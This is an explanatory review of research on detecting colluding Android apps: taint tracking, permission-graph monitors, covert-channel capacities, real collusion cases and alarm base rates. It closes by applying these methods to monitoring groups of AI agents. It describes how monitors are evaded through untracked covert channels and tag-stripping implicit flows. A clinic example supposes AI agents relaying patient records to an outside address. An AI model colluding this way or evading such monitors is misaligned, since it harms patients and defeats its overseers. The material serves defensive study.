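Tags also have to follow data from one app to another. TaintDroid gives each message a single tag that combines the tags of everything in it, and everything the receiving app reads from the message gets that tag. Files work the same way, with one tag per file. When tagged data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the kind of data, the app that sent it and the destination, but does not block the transfer.

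This design should catch the contacts app and the weather app stealing the address book. TaintDroid marks the entries as "contacts" when the first app reads them. The mark passes to the preferences file when the contacts app writes the entries there, and to the weather app's copy when that app reads the file. TaintDroid then logs the mark when the weather app sends the entries to the attacker's server. The system doesn't need to compare pairs of apps or look for suspicious combinations of permissions, because the mark stays with the data through any number of apps.

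Using one tag for a whole message or file saves time but can cause false alarms, because harmless data stored with a secret also counts as secret. The abstract version of the K model checker has the same problem. The worst case Enck and colleagues found was the subscriber's identity number on the SIM card. Parts of this number identify the country and the mobile network, and Android uses those parts in so many messages that the tag spread to a lot of harmless data. The researchers stopped tagging the number for their experiments.

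They also built a more precise version that tags individual bytes within a message. In a stress test, two apps exchanged messages as fast as they could. The ordinary version of TaintDroid made the exchange about 35% to 230% slower, depending on message size, while the more precise version made it 50% to 475% slower. The slowdown is much smaller in ordinary use. Creating an address book entry took 309 milliseconds instead of 275, and the phone's score on a calculation-heavy benchmark fell by 32%. The original *TaintDroid* paper had reported an overhead of 14% on such a benchmark. Android had since become faster at running apps, so the time spent on tracking was larger in proportion. With that improvement switched off, the newer version's overhead was 18%.

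Enck and colleagues tested TaintDroid on 30 popular apps in 2010. Half of them sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without asking for consent, and two-thirds handled some kind of private data suspiciously. The researchers checked the alarms against the phone's network traffic and found none that wrongly reported sensitive data leaving. But 37 of the reported transfers were clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to download a map. The study is good evidence that the tracking works on ordinary apps, but it provides little evidence about how well it detects collusion, because the researchers looked for leaks by individual apps whose developers had no particular reason to evade TaintDroid.

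### Copying data without its mark

An app can lose the mark deliberately. Suppose that the variable *secret* contains one marked bit, and that an app runs these two lines:

    if secret = 1 then copy := 1
    if secret = 0 then copy := 0

Afterwards, *copy* has the same value as *secret*. But the app set *copy* to a constant, so its tag is empty by the third rule above. An app that repeats this for every bit of the address book gets a complete, unmarked copy. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because the secret affects which instruction runs but no instruction copies it.

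An obvious remedy, marking everything an app does after it tests a secret, would create an enormous number of false alarms. For example, if an app checks whether the user is in France before choosing its menu language, every word in the menus would count as location data.

That remedy would also miss some implicit flows. Suppose the app sets *copy* to 0 in advance and then runs only the first line. If *secret* is 0, the line does nothing, so the monitor has no new value to mark, yet *copy* still reveals the secret. To catch this, the monitor would need to know what the app would have done with a different secret, which a single run cannot show. Enck and colleagues therefore state that tracking implicit flows fully requires some static analysis. They also suggest that static tools might search for code that uses implicit flows to remove marks, since such code would itself be a sign of malicious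 intent.

### Refusing links between dangerous combinations of apps

*XManDroid* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2011) checks which apps are in contact and what permissions they hold. It does not depend on marks, so implicit flows inside an app cannot defeat it. Android checks permissions when one app tries to contact another. If Android would allow the contact, XManDroid makes a second check against a graph of the links that apps have formed since the user installed them.

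The first version covered only contact through Android's own message system. A year later, Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, extended the graph to files and sockets, which are connection points that programs use to exchange data. The extended graph has four kinds of vertex:

- app sandboxes (apps from one developer can share a sandbox, and then count as one vertex);
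- system components, such as the service that controls the volume or the database that holds the contacts;
- files, including the sockets that programs on the same phone use;
- internet sockets.

An edge represents a message, an internet connection, a read, or a write. A message between apps counts as an edge in both directions, because a reply can carry data back.

Let P(A) and P(B) be the permissions of apps A and B, and let Z be a critical set of permissions that the policy's author doesn't want the two apps to combine. XManDroid refuses a new link if it would complete a path between A and B and

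Z ⊈ P(A), Z ⊈ P(B), and Z ⊆ P(A) ∪ P(B).

In words, neither app has all the permissions in Z, but the two have them all between them.

For the contacts app and the weather app, the critical set is Z = {READ_CONTACTS, INTERNET}. The contacts app has only READ_CONTACTS, and the weather app has only INTERNET. When the contacts app writes to a preferences file that other apps can read, XManDroid adds an edge from the app to the file. The weather app then requests to read the file, which would complete a path from the contacts app through the file to the weather app. Together the two apps have both permissions in Z, so XManDroid refuses the request.

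If the weather app also had permission to read contacts, it would hold every permission in Z by itself. XManDroid would then allow the link, and checks on single apps would have to catch that case. The condition also misses some larger groups. If Z contained three permissions and each of three apps held one, the three together would hold all of Z, but no two of them would satisfy the condition. XManDroid's policy language can describe longer paths, but somebody has to write a rule for them.

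Like ACiD's Prolog filter, XManDroid makes the same decision whether the file contains the address book or a colour scheme. But it has the advantage of acting only on links that apps form in practice. In 2011, Bugiel and colleagues compared it with Kirin, which checks permissions when the user installs an app. If Kirin had enforced the same rules, each of the 50 apps in their test would have conflicted with 27 others on average.

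Android's own services pose a problem similar to the one shared storage poses in static analysis. Almost every app uses them, and they run under a single user ID, so if they formed a single vertex, nearly every app on the phone would have a path to every other. XManDroid therefore gives each service and system database its own vertex. It also records which app wrote each value. When another app tries to read the value, XManDroid checks the writer and the reader against the policy and withholds the value if they break a rule.

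XManDroid can therefore interrupt Soundcomber's use of the volume setting without decoding the signal or recognising it as one. But XManDroid withholds a system service's value by returning an empty one, and Bugiel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between an empty value and a normal one can carry a bit of information.

### How well XManDroid did in its own tests

The researchers tested the 2011 version of XManDroid on seven attacks, four by colluding pairs of apps and three that exploited confused deputies. One pair imitated Soundcomber and communicated through the volume, the screen and the vibration setting. XManDroid blocked all seven attacks. Its policy contained rules written for these kinds of attack, so the result shows that it can enforce a suitable rule, but not that its rules would cover an attack nobody had described.

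Twenty students then used 50 popular apps on phones running XManDroid. It made 3,824 policy checks and refused 98 requests, or about 2.6%. All 98 refusals were false positives. Most had only a few causes:

- A custom launcher, an app for starting other apps, accounted for 29 of the 33 refusals between apps. It had many permissions, so it often formed a critical combination with the app it was starting.
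- The database of system settings accounted for 45 refusals.
- The power service accounted for 17.

Apps make these requests so often that the students noticed the disruption even at a rate of 2.6%. An app may also crash, because developers tend not to prepare for a refusal after the user has granted every permission their app requested.

The 2012 version produced no false positives when 25 people used 50 apps. By then the researchers had added filtering of individual values in system components, which the students' phones had lacked. They had also added a rule that let one app start another if the message contained no data. This exception suits launchers and accounts for some of the improvement in false positives, but Bugiel and colleagues note that colluding apps could use the empty messages as signals. They recommend narrower exceptions for users who need the strictest protection.

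The checks took little time. In the 2011 tests, a new decision added 13.1 milliseconds on average, while a repeated one added 0.1 because XManDroid had stored the answer. About 97% of the checks were repeats. The 2012 version took 6.2 milliseconds for a new decision, 0.4 for a repeated one and 3.3 for a file read. Users would not normally notice such delays, though one check in the 2011 tests took more than three-quarters of a second.

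### How fast the channels are

Most earlier tests of TaintDroid and XManDroid were designed by the monitors' own developers. In 2012, Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues tested both independently and more broadly in *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones*. They built six overt and ten covert channels, measured how fast each could carry data on two phones, and examined which ones the two monitors would catch. Their example of collusion, a contacts manager and a weather app, is an early form of the one ACiD later developed.

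The overt channels were fast. On one of the phones, a Nexus One, a direct socket connection carried 340 kilobits per second and a file in the phone's internal storage carried 292. Shared preferences carried 76, a broadcast message 41 and a file in external storage 12. The system log, a record of events where one app can write a message for another to find, was the slowest at 2.9 kilobits per second. All six were slower on the other phone, a Samsung Galaxy S.

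The covert channels varied much more:

| Covert channel | What the receiving app observes | Nexus One (bits per second) | Galaxy S (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of intent | The kind of message sent, not its contents | 3,351 | 4,324 |
| Socket discovery | Whether a socket is open | 2,611 | 1,648 |
| Multiple settings | Several phone settings at once | 240 | 285 |
| Thread count | How many tasks the sending app is running | 158 | 139 |
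| Automatic intents | Android's announcements that a setting has changed | 51 | 91 |
| Single setting | One phone setting | 47 | 66 |
| Free disk space | How much storage is left | 13 | 9.8 |
| Processor statistics | Android's record of how busy the processor has been | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Processor frequency | The speed at which the processor is running | 4.9 | 0.47 |
| Timing | How long the receiving app's own calculations take | 3.7 | 3.7 |

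In the timing channel, the sending app keeps the processor busy or leaves it idle, and the receiving app repeatedly times a calculation to tell which. The apps exchange no messages and share no files. On the Nexus One, a one and a zero differed by only about 6 milliseconds, so the receiver took five measurements and used the majority result.

Marforio and colleagues calculated that this channel could send the user's location, as two 32-bit numbers, in 19.4 seconds. The two apps have to synchronise first, which took about 10 seconds on the Nexus One, so sending the first location would take about half a minute. Sending a small set of names and phone numbers, totalling 135 bytes, would take about five minutes, which is still short for an app that can run in the background all night.

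The differences between channels matter more for larger files. A one-megabyte photograph would take 25 days to send at 3.7 bits per second, but about 40 minutes if the apps encoded it in the types of their intents. The slowest channel, processor frequency on the Galaxy S, needed 79 seconds to synchronise and then got almost 5% of its bits wrong. A location sent this way would take more than three and a half minutes and arrive with about three wrong bits, unless the apps took more time to correct errors.

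The Galaxy S was the more powerful phone, but channels often transmitted data more slowly on it. Marforio and colleagues attribute this partly to Samsung's larger number of background services, which disturbed the signals. Background activity therefore provides some accidental protection, but it only slows the channels.

The researchers also showed that an app can collude with a web page instead of a second installed app. In one experiment, an app without internet access varied the load on the processor, and a web page open in the phone's browser detected the changes by timing its own calculations. The page received about 1.3 bits per second and could send them to its own server.

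### Which channels each monitor caught

| Channel | TaintDroid | XManDroid |
|---|---|---|
| *Overt* | | |
| Internal storage | Caught | Caught |
| Broadcast intents | Caught | Caught |
| Shared preferences | Missed | Caught |
| External storage | Missed | Caught |
| System log | Missed | Missed |
| Socket communication | No result given | Caught |
| *Covert* | | |
| Type of intent | Missed | Caught |
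| Socket discovery | Missed | Caught |
| Thread count | Missed | Caught |
| Processor statistics | Missed | Caught |
| Single setting, multiple settings and automatic intents | Missed | Caught |
| Free disk space | Missed | Missed |
| Processor frequency | Missed | Missed |
| Timing | Missed | Missed |

Not all of these results come from direct tests. Marforio and colleagues concluded that TaintDroid would miss the covert channels because its developers had said that it doesn't track implicit flows. They also inferred some of XManDroid's results from its design, including at least part of the result for broadcast intents and sockets. They report no separate result for the channels that use phone settings, but they don't list them among the channels XManDroid misses. That agrees with Bugiel and colleagues' own tests of the volume and vibration settings.

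TaintDroid's failures on overt channels had ordinary technical causes. The external memory card used a file format with no room for TaintDroid's marks, so they disappeared when an app saved a file there. (The version that Enck and colleagues described in 2014 uses a different format.) Android writes to the system log with native code, which TaintDroid does not track. Marforio and colleagues were surprised that TaintDroid also missed shared preferences in their test, because its design should cover this standard example of collusion. Marforio and colleagues also found that TaintDroid raised an alarm when an app sent marked data over an ordinary web connection, but not when the app used another common internet protocol.

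Even the two successes depend on apps that do not try to remove the tags. Marforio and colleagues tried four ways of copying data without its tag, and the fastest processed more than 27 megabits per second. An app could strip the tags from an entire address book almost instantly and then send it through a fast overt channel. A developer who knows about TaintDroid therefore does not need covert channels.

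XManDroid caught far more channels than TaintDroid, but "caught" means something different in each column. TaintDroid reports that private data has left the phone. XManDroid blocks contact between two apps, even if their exchange is harmless, or denies all apps access to a source of information, such as the processor statistics, that some legitimate apps may need.

In their 2012 paper, Bugiel and colleagues wrote that their system had no false negatives because it assumed a link wherever there might be one. This holds only for links that the graph can represent. If one app fills the disk and another checks how much space is left, they share no file, so XManDroid adds no edge between them. It also adds none between two apps that merely compete for the processor. As Marforio and colleagues point out, developers can add a check for each new channel once someone has found it. Until then, the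 graph will show no connection between the apps.

### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than smartphones. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to that person. Lampson called the task of constraining the program this way the confinement problem.

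Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open them, which is essentially Soundcomber's file-lock channel. Schlegel and colleagues date such channels to 1989, but Lampson's earlier note describes this one and credits it to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Finally, the program could vary how much it computes, so that another program can read the signal from the speed of the whole system. Lampson introduced the term "covert channels" and gave this effect on system load as his example. Marforio and colleagues' timing channel uses the same principle.

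Forbidding a program to call any other program, including the operating system, would guarantee confinement. But a program that can't use the operating system can't open a file, and one that shares a processor still affects other programs. Any practical system therefore has to let the program use some shared resources and block each channel they create. Someone must first list those channels, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

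TaintDroid and XManDroid miss different channels, but for the same reason: each relies on a list. TaintDroid's rules list the ways data can move from one variable, message or file to another, while XManDroid builds its graph from a list of the ways apps can be in contact. Each works well for the channels on its list, but an attacker can evade it by using one that isn't listed.

Later work supports Lampson's pessimism. In *Towards a Systematic Study of the Covert Channel Attacks in Smartphones* (2014), Chandra, Lin and colleagues examined twelve hardware resources that Android apps share, and tested whether one app could change something in each that another could observe. Eleven could serve as covert channels, and two, the battery and the phone-call function, were new. The battery channel is too slow to be much use, at about five minutes per bit. But numbers written to the call log could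 carry more than 34 kilobits per second, eight times the rate of the fastest covert channel that Marforio and colleagues had measured, though the user might notice the calls. A systematic search like this is more thorough than waiting for attacks, but it can find only channels that use the resources and properties the researchers thought to include.

If a channel can't be closed, its capacity can sometimes be limited, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding alternative. Marforio and colleagues propose several ways to do this on a phone. For example, Android could give most apps only a rough reading of the time, which would disrupt the timing channel because it depends on differences of about 6 milliseconds. Games need accurate timing, however, and would have to request a new permission for it. Android could also give each app its own allowance of disk space and report only what remains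 of it, so that one app's files no longer affect the figure another app reads. They also suggest that analysts could compare how apps behave alone and together, which would not require a list of channels.

Limiting the speed of a covert channel protects large secrets better than small ones. Chandra and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that a covert channel becomes a significant threat above 100 bits per second. Soundcomber's screen channel ran at only about 5 bits per second and could still deliver a card number in 11 seconds. If Android could somehow hold every covert channel to a tenth of a bit per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take two and a half years to send, but a card number would take only nine minutes.

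## How often was collusion found in real apps, and how reliable were the alarms?

Researchers tested most of these tools on apps they had written themselves, so those tests can't show how common collusion is in practice. Bosu and colleagues used their static analysis tool, DIALDroid, to run the first large-scale search for collusion. They scanned 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were among the most downloaded on Google Play in June 2015 and 9,944 were malware from Virus Share, an online collection of samples.

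### What DIALDroid flagged on Google Play

The Google Play apps form about 5 billion pairs. DIALDroid flagged a pair for a collusive data leak, for privilege escalation (the receiving app had no permission to get the data on its own), or for both.

| Type of threat | Sending apps | Receiving apps | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak and privilege escalation | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
| Privilege escalation only | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |
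| Leak only | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |

Bosu and colleagues consider the 16,712 pairs in the first row the most serious. They make up about one in 300,000 of all pairs. Only 33 apps sent the data in these pairs, so each sender had about 500 receivers on average.

The numbers are so lopsided because every flagged pair used implicit intents, which any number of apps can accept. For example, a Muslim prayer-times app put the user's location in a general request to share text. DIALDroid found 1,540 apps that could accept the request and flagged 878 of them. The prayer app's developer had probably never heard of most of these apps. The number of pairs therefore depends heavily on how many apps accept common requests, so the number of senders is a better guide to how many developers did something questionable.

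DIALDroid found no leaks or privilege escalation through explicit intents, and Bosu and colleagues conclude that collusion research should concentrate on implicit intents. But a developer who writes two apps to work together knows the second app's name and has good reason to use it in an explicit intent. The result therefore also fits a simpler explanation, that most of the flagged pairs were accidental.

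The "leaks" in this scan were also often less serious than the word suggests. DIALDroid counted data as leaked if the receiving app wrote it to a preferences file or to the system log, and these two destinations accounted for 97% of the leaks in the full collection. Preferences files can be private to one app, and newer versions of Android show each app only its own log entries, so much of this data may never have left the phone. When the researchers counted only internet connections and text messages, 325 of the 16,712 pairs remained, involving 16 senders, as did 19 of the 6,783 pairs in the last row.

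Bosu and colleagues then chose ten flagged pairs at random and read their code. In five of them, the receiving app could not process the data the other app would send. One sender put the phone's identification number in a message as text, but the receiver was written to read the location of a file. The receiver's manifest listed such messages as accepted, so Android would have delivered this one, and the app would have crashed or done nothing. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths.

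### Why the code did not reveal intention

One pair that could send data off the phone was an app for paraglider pilots and an app for sending cheap text messages. The first put the user's location in a request to write a text message. The second had no permission to read the location, but it could accept the request and send the text to a phone number. This counts as both a leak and privilege escalation, but it is also what would happen if a pilot wanted to text their position to a friend.

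Bosu and colleagues found it "extremely challenging" to infer developers' intent from such cases, because theft and carelessness can produce the same flow of data.

Data leaks between two apps are less likely to be accidental if the same developer wrote both, but a company may have harmless reasons to share data between its own products. DIALDroid found 200 message channels with privilege escalation between apps from the same developer, but 194 of them passed on only the name of the user's country. The other six, in three pairs of apps, passed on a specific location. In one pair, a price comparison app could send the location to a shopping advice app that had no permission to read it.

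The malware samples made up 9% of the full collection but were the source of 52% of the collusive leaks. Malware therefore seems to send private data to other apps more often than ordinary apps do. But this doesn't show that the malware had partners, because its messages could reach the same non-colluding apps as the prayer app's messages.

### The MoPlus apps

Blasco and colleagues discovered the first known case of collusion in real use while examining how the apps in their collection used shared preferences. Some apps could read other apps' preferences files. The researchers reviewed these apps by hand and traced the behaviour to MoPlus, a software development kit (SDK), or ready-made code that developers build into their own apps. They found MoPlus in 5,056 installation packages, which were versions of 20 apps. Seven of the 20 carried the name of Baidu, a large Chinese internet company.

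Researchers at the security company Trend Micro had already identified MoPlus as malicious in November 2015. It ran a small web server on the phone, through which an attacker could read the user's location, add contacts and, on some phones, install apps without asking. The kit had whatever permissions its host app had. Blasco and colleagues discovered that the copies of MoPlus on a phone also coordinated with one another:

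1. Each app that contained the kit gave itself a priority score. The score was higher if the app could change the contacts list, and higher still if it was part of the phone's original system. An app without the minimum permissions scored zero.
2. The app wrote its score to a preferences file that other apps could read.
3. Each app read the others' scores.
4. Each app then sent an intent to the one with the highest score, and that app alone ran the server.

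Computer scientists call this procedure leader election. According to Asăvoae and colleagues, the copies needed it because they all received commands through the same port, a numbered connection point, and would otherwise have interfered with one another. Leader election also gave the attacker the most privileged app on the phone.

The MoPlus apps exchanged only scores, and the winning app carried out the attack with its own permissions. Most earlier research had predicted that collusion would move private data from an app that can read it to an app that can send it out. A tool that tracks private data would have found none in the MoPlus files. Asăvoae and colleagues still classify the case as collusion because they count saving and reading the scores as part of the threat.

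Such an attack could work in practice because the apps share a kit. Two apps can collude only if the same person installs both, which is unlikely if they are obscure. If many popular apps contain the kit, a person is much more likely to install two of them, and the apps' developers don't need to know about the arrangement.

The case is weaker evidence that collusion helps malware avoid detection. Every MoPlus app contained the whole harmful program, so analysts could find it by examining a single app. Trend Micro had reported it before anyone noticed the coordination. But an analyst who tested one app alone could not have predicted its behaviour on a user's phone, where it might do nothing because another app had a higher score.

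### Later cases

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that sent private data off the phone without having permission to read it. They treated this as a sign that a channel was already in use, and did not search for particular channels. They ran 88,113 Google Play apps automatically on modified phones, testing each version for ten minutes with random taps and swipes, and searched the network traffic for private data, including in coded form. They then took apart one app for each kind of suspicious transmission to find out how it had obtained the data.

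This led the researchers to two more kits, from Baidu and a Chinese company called Salmonads. Both passed on the phone's IMEI, a permanent number that identifies the handset. When an app with permission to read the IMEI contained one of these kits, the kit saved the number in a hidden file on external storage, where other apps with the same kit could read it. The researchers changed the numbers in these files and saw the apps send the altered numbers to the companies' servers, which is strong evidence that the apps were taking the data from the files.

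Thirteen apps did this during the tests. A search for distinctive text from the kits' code found it in 159 apps. Baidu's kit was in 153 of them, including two Samsung apps with more than 500 million installations each. Twenty of the 153 had no permission to read the IMEI, and users had installed those 20 at least 700 million times in total.

Researchers had predicted this kind of collusion, though with the address book instead of the IMEI. But Blasco and colleagues' large search did not cover external storage, and DIALDroid covers only messages, so neither could have found these apps through the file they shared.

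Reardon and colleagues were also more confident about intention than Bosu and colleagues. They accept that some apps may get around permissions by accident, as with a photo app that sent its company the locations stored in users' pictures. But they argue that code that can get data through the permission system and also contains a way around it does "not easily admit an innocent explanation". They consider an innocent explanation even less likely if the code saves the data for other apps to read. A workaround can therefore be evidence of intention in a way that a data flow alone is not.

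A more recent case involved websites. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) showed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had linked people's web browsing to their apps through localhost, an address that lets one program on a phone open a network connection to another on the same phone. When someone visited a site containing Meta's advertising script, the script sent an identifier from the browser to the Facebook or Instagram app. The app passed it to Meta, which could then connect the visit to the person's account, even if they had used private browsing or deleted their cookies. In Yandex's version, the app gave the phone's advertising identifier to the script, which sent it to Yandex.

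Yandex had used this method since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. In April 2025, the researchers had used a simulated Android phone in the United States to visit the 100,000 most popular websites. On 17,368 of them, a script tried to reach localhost through WebRTC, a browser technology meant for calls, and Meta was responsible for 99.2% of these. On 1,379 sites, some of which may also be in the first count, a script tried to reach localhost through ordinary web requests, and Yandex was responsible for 95.1% of these.

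A web page is not an installed app, so this falls outside ACiD's definition, but it has the same structure. The script had data on which page the person was visiting, the app had data on who the person was, and linking the two required both.

It was also hard to detect for the same reason. The 100,000 websites and 5,000 apps in the study form 500 million combinations, so Vlummens and colleagues used the website visits to narrow the search before examining apps closely. Even then, a test could easily miss the behaviour. Meta's apps began listening only after the user had switched to another app, whereas automated tests usually keep the app on the screen. Yandex's apps waited about three days, far longer than the ten minutes for which Reardon and colleagues ran each version. Some sites also connect to localhost for logging in or detecting fraud, so such a connection is not suspicious in itself.

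### Why most alarms would be false

These cases show that apps do collude, but they don't show that a typical alarm is correct. How often alarms are correct depends on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are collusive. In the validation test of ACiD's probabilistic filter, 94% of the alarms were correct, but half the app pairs tested were collusive.

Suppose instead that one pair in 10,000 colludes and that the filter, with the same error rates, checks a million pairs:

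- 100 pairs collude, and the filter flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 pairs do not collude, and the filter flags about 58,300 of them, or 7 in every 120.
- Only 95 of roughly 58,400 alarms are correct, or about 0.16%.

An analyst would have to examine about 600 alarms to find one colluding pair. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take nearly 10,000 hours. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of colluding pairs that the filter catches and f the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags, the probability that an alarm is correct is

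P(collusion | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption and may be too high. Asăvoae and colleagues describe the real rate as "close to zero as far as anyone knows" and conclude that the filter would be useful in practice only if its false-positive rate were extremely small. For even half the alarms in the example to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 10,500.

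The researchers point out that a higher threshold would have removed all the false alarms from their test but missed more colluding pairs. Even so, a filter that makes no mistakes on 120 harmless pairs could have a false-positive rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, it would raise 25,000 false alarms in the example. Showing that the rate is as low as one in 10,500 would require testing the filter on more than 30,000 harmless pairs without a single error.

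Finding that an app can communicate with others only slightly raises the odds that it colludes. Asăvoae and colleagues cite a figure of 84.4% for the share of non-colluding apps that can do so. Even if every colluding app can too, the finding multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.844, or about 1.2.

A second test would help more. If it had the same error rates as the filter and made its mistakes independently, about 2.6% of the pairs flagged by both would be collusive. Real tests are unlikely to be that independent, because any tool that searches for private data moving between apps would tend to flag a photo app that shares pictures with an email app.

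The calculation also treats each pair as a separate case, but real collusion came in clusters. The 20 MoPlus apps form 190 pairs, all with the same cause. Once analysts know about a kit, they can search each app for its code instead of checking pairs, as Reardon and colleagues did. This makes known forms of collusion much easier to find, but someone must still discover each new one.

### Attempts to separate collusion from collaboration

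Permissions alone are a poor way to tell harmful pairs of apps from harmless ones. Elish, Yao and Ryder (2015), in *On the Need of Precise Inter-App ICC Classification for Detecting Android Malware*, applied some of XManDroid's rules to 20 pairs of apps from Google Play that they considered benign. The rules classified 11 of the pairs as colluding.

A better clue may be whether the user asked for the transfer. In *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020) used static analysis to check whether a tap or typed input triggered each message. They also checked whether the message contained sensitive data, whether any app could contact the receiving component, and whether that component could do something important, such as use the network. A message that no user action had triggered received the highest risk rating if it could reach an unprotected component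 that performed such an operation.

A search of 7,251 apps from Google Play found 197 pairs that communicated through explicit intents, and 19.7% of these pairs were risky under the new rules. A pair could be risky under these rules without passing on any private data, so this result is consistent with DIALDroid's finding of no explicit-intent leaks. XManDroid's rules produced about four times as many warnings for the same pairs. Fewer warnings mean less work for analysts, but the sample had no known colluding apps, so the comparison can't show whether the new rules would miss real attacks.

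In *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration*, Asavoae, Blasco and colleagues (2018) looked for features that a machine-learning program could use to tell the two apart. They compared eight apps containing MoPlus with apps from Amazon and Facebook, which work together when a user uses Facebook to share a product from Amazon's shop.

| Feature | MoPlus apps | Amazon and Facebook apps |
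|---|---|---|
| Tool used to disguise the code | A common one in three of the eight apps, unknown or none in the rest | The same common one in Facebook's app, unknown or none in Amazon's |
| Description in the app store | Does not mention cooperation with the other apps | Amazon's mentions sharing through Facebook |
| Checks which other apps are present | Yes | Yes |
| Share of declared permissions that a pair uses | 17–29% | 10–18% |
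| Permissions a pair uses without declaring them | None in 21 pairs, one or two in 7 | None |
| Similarity of code between different apps (0 to 1) | 0.008–0.174 | 0.26 |

Asavoae and colleagues considered the permission results promising, but the ranges overlap, and there were only three harmless pairs, all of which included Facebook. The difference also contradicts the reasoning behind the feature. The researchers had expected malicious developers to request many permissions they didn't need, which would make the share of permissions in use lower for the MoPlus apps, but it was higher.

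Code similarity was no better at identifying collusion. The researchers expected colluding apps to share code because the same people would probably have written them, but the Amazon and Facebook apps were more alike than any two different MoPlus apps. The measurement was also unreliable. One app's original source code scored only 0.07 for similarity with a version reconstructed from the finished app.

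The store descriptions are the most useful feature in the table because they can show whether the apps' cooperation has a documented purpose, which is the difference between collaboration and collusion. But a malicious developer can write a reassuring description too. The researchers also wanted to measure how honestly an app explains a transfer on screen, for example with a "Share" button, but found no suitable tool.

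They did not train a program on these features, because they knew of only one set of colluding apps. One alternative they suggest is to train it only on harmless apps and have it flag anything unusual. This needs no colluding examples, but unusual apps are not necessarily malicious, so the low base rate would remain a problem.

Asavoae and colleagues therefore also recommend changing Android to make developers declare in the manifest every way their app communicates with other apps and every internet address it may contact. Analysts could then compare an app's behavior with its declarations and treat any undeclared channel as a warning sign, even if nobody could prove why it was there.

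## Which detection methods carry over to AI agents?

Groups of AI agents already come with part of the declaration that Asavoae and colleagues wanted from Android developers. The software that runs an agent has to give the language model a description of each tool it may call, so an analyst can usually list what each agent can do before it starts work. Predicting what an agent will do with the data it reads is much harder, because no code specifies that in advance.

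The main parts of the comparison are:

| Apps | AI agents | Where the likeness holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Agent | Each can pass a check on its own and still supply one part of a harmful whole | An app's code usually stays the same between updates, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read |
| Permission | Tool access | Both limit what one app or agent can do directly | A single tool, such as a command line, can do the work of many permissions |
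| Intent | Message | A monitor can record the sender, the recipient and the contents | An intent has fixed fields that a tool can compare, but a message is free text that can change what the recipient decides to do |
| Shared preferences | Shared memory | One party writes and another reads later, without any message between them | A preferences file holds named values, but an agent may find a memory by its meaning and then rewrite it |
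| Software kit | Common base model | Both put the same behaviour into many products whose developers may not know one another | An analyst can search apps for a kit's code, but finding the same model in two agents reveals little, because many harmless agents share one |

Agents are also easier to replace than apps. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can copy, alter or restart an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans an agent for colluding, the developer can change the model slightly and release it again, and nobody has settled how large a change makes it a new agent. A list of known colluders would go out of date much faster than a list of apps containing MoPlus.

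### Three agents and three methods

Suppose a clinic uses three agents. Agent A can read patients' records, agent B has no tools and writes summaries, and agent C can send email. Each week, A passes records to B, B passes a summary of unpaid bills to C, and C emails it to the clinic's manager. One week, C also sends the summary to an address outside the clinic.

The simplest method is the permission-combination rule from XManDroid, applied to tools. Let the critical set be Z = {read records, send email}. Agent A has only the first tool and agent C has only the second, so the rule flags the pair before any agent runs. To prepare, someone only has to list each agent's tools and decide which ones can read private data and which can send data out.

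The rule would raise the same alarm if A and C worked on unrelated tasks and never exchanged anything. In a company with 20 agents that can read private data and 30 others that can send email, the rule would flag 600 pairs. Checking only agents that contact each other directly would remove most of these alarms, but it would miss the clinic's leak, because A and C communicate only through B. ACiD's probabilistic filter failed to link the first and last of the three address-book apps for the same reason.

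A system graph would find the connection. It would have a vertex for each agent, shared file and memory store, and the monitor would add an edge whenever an agent sent a message or used a file. After A sent the records to B, a message from B to C would complete a path from A to C, and a monitor that followed XManDroid's rule would refuse that message. The graph takes more preparation, because the developer has to identify every channel the agents can use. The monitor would refuse the message even if it contained only "report finished", so the manager would never get a weekly summary.

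Some groups of agents would be hard to represent in such a graph. For example, if every message goes through one coordinating agent, there is a path between almost any two agents. XManDroid handles this problem in Android's shared services by recording which app wrote each value. The same method could work for a memory store whose entries stay separate, but it would work less well for a coordinating agent, because the model may combine several agents' messages in one reply.

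Taint marks could distinguish the email to the manager from the one to the outside address. When A reads the records, the monitor attaches a mark listing the people allowed to see them. If the mark reaches C's email, the monitor checks whether the recipient is on that list. Someone has to specify the sources, the sinks and the permitted readers in advance.

The monitor also needs a rule for whether the mark should carry over to B's summary. Suppose a record reads "Maria Lopez, 54, started insulin in March and has missed two payments", and B writes "One diabetic patient in her fifties is behind on her bills". The summary reveals private information but shares almost no words with the record, and B inferred the diagnosis from the insulin.

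### Why marks spread through a language model

TaintDroid can follow a calculation because each instruction specifies which variables it uses. If a program calls a function whose code is unavailable, analysts rely on a summary of which inputs can reach the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts cannot derive one for a language model in the usual way, because no code describes what happens inside the call. An analysis can ignore the call and miss every flow that passes through it, or it can give the output the marks of all the inputs. The second choice is safer, but it causes "label creep", in which marks spread to text that the secret never influenced.

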